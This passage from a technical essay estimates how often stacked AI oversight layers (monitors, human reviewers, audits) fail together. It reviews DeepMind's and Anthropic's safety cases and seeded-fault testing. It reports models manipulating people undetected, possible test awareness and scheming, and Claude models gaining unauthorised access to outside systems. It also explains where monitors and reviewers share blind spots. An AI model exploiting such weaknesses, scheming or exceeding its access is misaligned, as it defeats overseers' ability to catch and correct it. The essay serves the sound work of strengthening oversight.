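Yang and Park applied it to student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, well above THERP's 5% for low dependence.

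These estimates are very uncertain, because each comes from 12 to 16 runs with only one or two joint failures. For the pair with the lowest value, the first action failed in about five runs, and the second also failed in one of them. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in five runs is about 0.5% to 72%. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so values near zero were unlikely to appear among them.

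The result also depends on k, which Yang and Park did not measure. They took a value of 0.001 from SPAR-H because they assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in their data. If students would have failed the second action 10% of the time anyway, the lowest estimate falls from 20% to 11%.

Yang and Park also looked for features that make two actions more dependent. Dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the actions were in different parts of the operators' display. It was 28 points higher when they called for different kinds of mental activity, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are two stages of one task. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary. It also provides little evidence about a second person checking the first, since the same student performed both actions. A company can apply the formula to its own tests but has no reason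 to use these values.

### How a first failure changes the second task

THERP raises the second miss rate without explaining why it should rise. A newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, asks what the first failure changed for the person doing the second task. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, distinguish three types of dependency:

- **Consequential dependency** means that the outcome of the first failure directly affects the second task, for example by using up time.
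- **Resource-sharing dependency** means that the tasks compete for the same people or equipment.
- **Cognitive dependency** means that the misunderstanding behind the first failure carries over to the second task.

The analyst first checks whether the two tasks have the same function, staff, location or procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. If there is no such link, the second error rate stays as it was. It goes to 100% if both tasks follow the same procedure, a flaw in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to discover the flaw in between. In all other cases, the analyst gives each link a low, medium or high value and combines the values with the second task's own rate:

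dependent miss rate = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Suppose auditors miss 10% of the faults in the changes they open. They look for the same faults as the reviewer, using the same checklist and starting from the summary the reviewer approved. The method's value for a mild bias carried over between tasks with the same function is 0.05, and its medium value for a shared procedure is also 0.05. The auditors' miss rate on changes the reviewer wrongly approved is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.19. With the high values, 0.3 and 0.35, it is 0.59. Analysts who lack the information to choose a level have to use the high value. These values are for nuclear plants, so the example shows only how the method works.

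An analyst can leave out a link if something breaks it, such as a different crew or a separate source of information. In the audit, reading the code before the summary might break a link. The method also gives values for lack of time. Closeness in time adds nothing if people have more than four times as long as they need, and 0.1 if they have between one and two times as long.

Kichline and colleagues also describe a detailed version, in which the analyst works out the second task's new conditions and recalculates its error rate from them instead of using ready-made values for the links. Suppose that a clean verdict from the monitor sends a change to a fast queue, where the engineer has half the usual time and sees only a short summary. The engineer's miss rate for those changes is then 25% or 45%, as in the two-condition example, instead of 5%. If the monitor misses 10% of faults, the two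 layers together miss between 2.5% and 4.5%, compared with the 0.5% an analyst would estimate from testing the engineer in good conditions.

This method applies differently to AI oversight than to nuclear plants. In a control room, a failed action often makes the situation visibly stranger, which is one reason the next action becomes harder. When a monitor misses a fault, nothing looks wrong, and the miss affects the reviewer only through what the monitor passes on, such as a reassuring verdict.

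### When alerts exceed the reviewers' capacity

Resource-sharing can matter more than a monitor's accuracy, because every alert takes staff time. In another example with invented figures, one monitor catches 80% of faults and raises 80 alerts a day, while a second catches 95% and raises 200. Staff can read 100 alerts a day and recognise 90% of the real faults among the alerts they read.

The company stops a fault only if the monitor flags it, someone reads the alert, and that person recognises the fault. The share of faults stopped is therefore

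monitor's catch rate × share of alerts read × share of faults recognised

This is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 72% for the monitor with 80 alerts and 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 43% for the monitor with 200 alerts. By itself, the more sensitive monitor misses a quarter as many faults as the other, but the company that uses it lets through about twice as many.

The calculation assumes that staff read alerts in no useful order. The sensitive monitor becomes the better choice if the 100 alerts it ranks as most suspicious contain more than 84% of the real faults it flags, or if the company hires enough people to read at least 169 alerts a day. The calculation also assumes that a change goes ahead if nobody reads its alert. The company could hold every flagged change until someone reads its alert, but the backlog would grow by 100 alerts a day, which would increase the pressure to approve changes without reading their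 alerts.

Staff could instead read all 200 alerts, spending half as long on each. This beats reading half of them carefully as long as they still recognise more than 45% of the faults. To match the less sensitive monitor, they would have to recognise 76%. The best choice therefore depends on how much accuracy people lose when they hurry, which the company can measure on its own alerts.

If the company can adjust a monitor's sensitivity but can't rank the alerts, the best setting is usually the one that produces just as many alerts as staff can review. Beyond that point, staff can review a new alert only by skipping another. Extra sensitivity then helps only if the catch rate grows by a larger percentage than the number of alerts. In the example, the number of alerts grows by 150% and the catch rate by 19%.

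Adding a layer can also lower the catch rate if it draws on the same people. Suppose the company with 80 alerts a day moves some staff to an audit, leaving enough to read only 60 alerts. The alerts now stop 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54% of faults. The audit, which again opens only one change in five, catches 18% of the faults that get past the alerts. Even if the audit's misses are independent of the other layers' misses, the total catch rate is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.18 ≈ 62%, down from 72% before the company added the audit.

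Limited capacity can also make two individually harmless changes harmful in combination. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of faults with only 60 alerts a day, while staff can still read 100. If the number of alerts rises to 100, staff can read them all, and the company still stops 72% of faults. If absences cut capacity to 60 alerts but the number of alerts stays at 60, it also stops 72%. If both happen on the same day, staff read 60 of 100 alerts, and the company stops only 43% of faults. Neither adding nor multiplying the separate effects would predict this, because each change has no effect by itself. A company that tested its alert system once on a busy day and once on a short-staffed day would therefore miss the problem.

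## Checking an estimate and deciding what to change

An estimate of joint failure often reaches the people who rely on it as a single number, without the assumptions behind it. Four questions help to recover them:

1. Where did each miss rate come from? A useful answer describes the faults, who or what looked for them, and the workload at the time. It also explains whether the layer saw every fault or only those that earlier layers had passed.
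2. What do the layers share? The answer should cover models, logs, summaries, staff and deadlines, for the particular kind of work in question.
3. Which dependence model did the estimator use? An estimator who didn't choose one has probably multiplied the miss rates, and so assumed independence.
4. How far does the answer move under a different model?

An outsider can often answer the last question with a calculator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has three layers that each miss 10% of faults, and reports a joint miss rate of 0.1%. The methods described earlier give very different results for the same three layers:

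| Assumption | Joint miss rate | Joint misses per 2,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.0010 | 2 |
| Low dependence of each layer on the one before (THERP) | 0.0021 | 4 |
| Moderate dependence (THERP) | 0.0052 | 10 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.0107 | 21 |
| Deadline weeks that weaken every layer | 0.0168 | 34 |
| High dependence (THERP) | 0.0303 | 61 |
| All layers miss the same faults | 0.1 | 200 |

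If the company could tolerate 100 joint misses a year, every row except the last would be acceptable, and the choice of model would hardly matter. If it can tolerate only ten, the dependence assumption almost entirely determines the decision.

In that case, it helps to work backwards from the limit of ten joint misses a year. If a common cause defeats all three layers, the stack exceeds that limit once the beta factor is above about 0.04. The international standard for safety electronics gives values of up to 0.1 for sensors, so a value below 0.04 for AI checkers and hurried reviewers needs measurements to support it.

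### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

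Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. To succeed at sabotage under similar oversight, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness (some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it). Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The argument depends on the human checks but includes no miss rate for any of them.

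Google DeepMind labelled its evidence for the claim about employees "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of assertion. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could stop the model. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without those details, nobody can work out the reviewers' workload.

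The reviewers expected workload to matter because AI systems can produce more than people can read. They also listed automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation as predictable weaknesses of human oversight. They could cite Google DeepMind's own tests as evidence on manipulation, since models in those tests swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

They also object that the layers share possible causes of failure. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI, a flaw in those systems could also weaken the oversight. Barrett and colleagues concluded that Google DeepMind had not established that its layers were independent. They asked for evidence of that independence and of how reviewers and monitors perform in realistic adversarial conditions.

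The same problem affects the tests of the model. Google DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Failing all 11 is therefore much weaker evidence of inability than failing 11 distinct tests would be.

The reviewers' historical counterexamples are less convincing. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but both were accidents, so they don't show how often oversight would stop a deliberate saboteur. The Knight Capital loss also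 falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. In the original paper, it had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees people, and that large volumes of AI-written code might weaken code review.

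How serious the objections are depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws. They argued only that the published evidence does not establish that the oversight would work, and did not try to show that it would fail. Because the argument has no miss rates or dependence model, nobody can calculate how much its conclusion would change under different assumptions.

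### A risk report that combines several safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a better test of the questions because it combines many safeguards in one argument. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It then argues that safeguards such as monitoring after the fact, isolated test environments, review of code changes, and classifiers that block actions would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

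Anthropic judges catastrophe "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is pervasive and unknown. Rating these cases separately is the right approach for the calculation, because the chain rule requires the safeguards' failure rate when earlier checks have already failed, and pervasive, unknown misalignment is the case those checks would have missed.

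Several parts of the argument could still fail from a common cause, and Anthropic lists some such causes as limitations. For example, its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The claim about capabilities would then be wrong, and a misaligned model might also be better at passing the alignment assessment and avoiding the monitors. Anthropic would need to check whether "somewhat likely" already allows for this.

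Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. They are based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them can justify a stronger conclusion, but here too, how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

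Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of hidden misalignment and passes two assessments. Each would miss the problem 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If their misses are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to

0.1 × 0.2² ÷ (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9) ≈ 0.4%

If both assessments miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and the chance falls only to about 2.2%. A model might pass both because it can tell when people are testing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

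A miss rate measured on one component of a monitoring system leaves out everything that happens after that component raises an alert. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had tested its whole monitoring system. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company amended it to clarify that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The August report has a section on evaluations of automated monitoring, and a reader should check whether those evaluations cover every step from an alert to a person acting on it.

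Workload also matters. In February, an AI supervisor at Anthropic was flagging roughly 10,000 code edits and commands a week. If a person took five minutes to review each one (an invented figure), the work would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers.

Coverage can also differ between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. The filters guard against misuse rather than misalignment, but an inventory should likewise count their miss rate on that work as 100%.

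Two further checks on the August report are not fully independent of what they check. One is Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers Claude's own model family. The other is an outside review by METR, which Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the company's account can find faults in its reasoning more easily than facts it left out. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) had also received non-public evidence from Anthropic.

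### How many seeded faults a test needs

A seeded fault is a known fault that testers put into the stream of work to see which layers catch it. Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, and no seeded fault gets past every layer. They need enough faults that a stack with a joint miss rate of exactly 0.1% would have produced such a clean result at most 5% of the time:

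0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995, or about 3,000 faults. If one fault gets past every layer, the testers need about 4,700 faults in total, and if two do, they need about 6,300.

A stack can meet the target and still fail the test. If its true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of stopping all 3,000 faults. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A company that plans for exactly 3,000 faults will therefore probably need more unless its stack is far better than the target.

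Reviewers need to see only the seeded faults that the monitor passed, and auditors only those that the reviewers approved, because a fault that one layer catches can't be a joint miss. If the monitor misses 10% of the 3,000, reviewers receive 300. These should be mixed in with ordinary changes, because people who receive only faulty code will expect faults. If each reviewer checks 20 changes a day and one contains a seeded fault, ten reviewers would finish in six working weeks. Someone has to keep a list of the seeded faults and make sure that none goes live. The auditors can work on copies.

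Even at that pace, faults would be 25 times as common as in a queue where one change in 500 is faulty. This may make the reviewers more alert than usual, in which case their measured miss rate would be too low. A company can avoid this bias by continuing to seed faults at the same rate after the test. Ghanem lists regular exposure to seeded faults among the conditions for effective human review, because it keeps people practised at checking.

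### Busy periods and separate classes of fault

The 3,000 faults also have to reach the layers under realistic conditions. In the deadline example, each layer misses 5% of faults in ordinary weeks and 55% in deadline weeks, and the true joint miss rate is about 1.7%. If the company tests only in ordinary weeks, it has a 69% chance of seeing no joint misses among the 3,000 faults. It would then report a joint miss rate below 0.1%, although the true rate is about 17 times that limit.

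Testing the two kinds of week separately solves this. A tenth of the faults arise in deadline weeks, so the joint miss rate in those weeks must be below 1% for deadline weeks to add less than 0.1% to the total. To show that, the company would need to seed about 300 faults in deadline weeks and see no joint miss. In the example, about 50 of those 300 would get past every layer, so the company would discover the problem almost at once.

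Averages can hide classes of fault where oversight is weak in the same way. A checker may fail independently of the agent on memory-handling faults, yet miss the same user-permission faults as the agent. Ghanem proposes measuring coincident failure separately for each class, with a confidence interval. Ghanem's test set also contains matched examples without a fault, which can be used to measure how often a checker raises false alarms.

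Measuring the joint miss rate separately for each class of fault requires a much larger test. If only 30 of 3,000 seeded faults concern user permissions and the stack stops them all, its joint miss rate on that class could still be as high as 9.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% for each of six classes would take 18,000 faults. Most companies would have to accept a looser limit for rare classes or concentrate on the classes that could do the most harm.

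Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever a company changes or retrains a model in either role, and rotating the test faults while keeping them confidential. Ghanem did not run an experiment, so we don't yet know how practical this is. The measurement is also only as good as the set of test faults.

### When seeded faults differ from real ones

Testers can seed only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Suppose a stack passes the 3,000-fault test, but 1% of real faults are of a kind that nobody seeded, and every layer misses the same half of these. Those missed faults alone produce a joint miss rate of 0.5%, five times the limit. Seeding more faults of the kinds already tested would not reveal this.

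Real past faults help to check an estimate, but they include only the faults that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and reported three incidents in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident.

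Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The known incidents acted as seeded faults, and finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan misses few, because a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Earlier searches had also found these four, so any that remain may be harder to detect.

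Faults that customers or outsiders report provide another check. If an estimate predicts two joint misses a year and five are reported in three months, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because if it were right, five or more would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 three-month periods. A lack of reports doesn't show that the estimate is right or too high, because the stack may have caught everything or nobody may have noticed the misses yet.

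### Choosing a remedy

The best change depends on why the layers fail together, and every option has a cost:

| Remedy | What it interrupts | Main cost | When it does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different kind of checker | Blind spots that AI models share | Staff have to write and update its rules and deal with its false alarms | The faults fall outside its rules |
| Separate evidence | Reliance on one log or summary | A second record to build, protect and read | Reviewers would not recognise the fault in any record |
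| Scope set by someone else | A narrow question that several layers have inherited | Time from people who know what the product is for, and longer reviews | Reviewers have no time for the wider question |
| Protected review time | Haste that weakens several layers at once | Later releases or more reviewers | Extra time would not help people recognise the fault |
| Fewer alerts | Competition for the same staff | The monitor flags fewer real faults | Staff already read every alert with care |
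| Removing a layer | Reliance on a weak check, and its use of shared staff | The loss of every fault that only this layer catches | The freed time goes to other work |

The earlier stack with both a shared blind spot and deadline weeks lets through about 52 of 2,000 faults. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would reduce this to 38. Adding a different kind of checker instead, one that catches half of all faults independently of the other layers, would reduce it to 26. Giving the reviewer as much time in deadline weeks as in ordinary ones would reduce it to 22, if that brings the reviewer's miss rate down to its ordinary level. Combining the different checker with the extra reviewer time would reduce it to 11.

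Of the 22 faults that remain after protecting the reviewer's time, 20 come from the blind spot, so giving the reviewer even more time would help very little. The new checker would be the obvious next step. If the company had few deadline weeks, it should probably buy the checker first.

Rule-based checkers did well in Yang's tests on familiar work. Ghanem describes their weakness as limited coverage rather than a lack of independence. For example, an automatic code analyser may miss a broken business rule, and no tool that compares code with a specification can detect that the specification itself is wrong. That is a strong reason to have someone outside the development team set the scope, preferably the person responsible for what the product should do.

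The audit benefits most from separate evidence. In the code example, auditors could examine the agent's recorded actions and the original request before reading the summary. Based on Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of graded independence, changing who employs the auditors may achieve much less if they still use the same records.

A company can protect review time only if it knows how long a proper review takes. Ghanem suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs, and tracking the length of the queue. A rule that reviewers must "take care" costs the company nothing but doesn't protect their time. Holding a release until they finish does protect it, but is expensive, which may be why companies rarely promise it. A reviewer who cannot delay a release is responsible for preventing harm without having the power to do so, and Gaube and colleagues warn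 that poorly designed oversight of this kind creates an illusion of control.

Companies can also reduce the number of requests that reach reviewers. Ghanem proposes letting an AI system carry out actions without individual approval if they are reversible and stay within limits that an accountable person has set. People would then audit a sample. Some faulty actions would take effect before anyone saw them, so the company would first need to test that it can undo them. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume this would catch more faults than having people approve every action.

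Removing a layer is hard to defend after an accident, so companies may keep checks that do no good. According to Ghanem, one warning sign is a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors. Before removing a layer, a company can seed faults and count how many only that layer catches. It should then run the stack without the layer for a trial period, since people who had relied on it may check more carefully once it is gone.

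### Why correlated layers can still be worth having

Stacking layers still helps when they tend to fail together. Suppose a monitor misses 200 of 2,000 faults, and a reviewer who misses 10% when working alone has high dependence on it. The reviewer still catches 90 of those 200. An independent reviewer would catch 180, so dependence halves the benefit. In Yang's test, the two AI judges missed many of the same dangerous actions, but together they let through about half as many as either did alone.

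Programs that AI agents write show a similar pattern. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which taking the majority answer from three such programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, although the programs shared many faults. In another study that Ghanem cites, combining five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Both results support using several programs, but they also show that a company would overestimate the benefit if it used the product rule.

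Whether to add a correlated layer is therefore an ordinary question of cost. If the reviewer in the example costs $90,000 a year (an invented figure), the company pays $1,000 for each extra fault caught. It would have expected to pay $500 if it had assumed that the layers fail independently. The reviewer may well be worth having at either price, provided the new layer does not weaken the others or take staff away from them. These calculations cover accidental faults, but an adversary looks for weaknesses that all the layers share, so average miss rates make a stack look safer against attack than it is.
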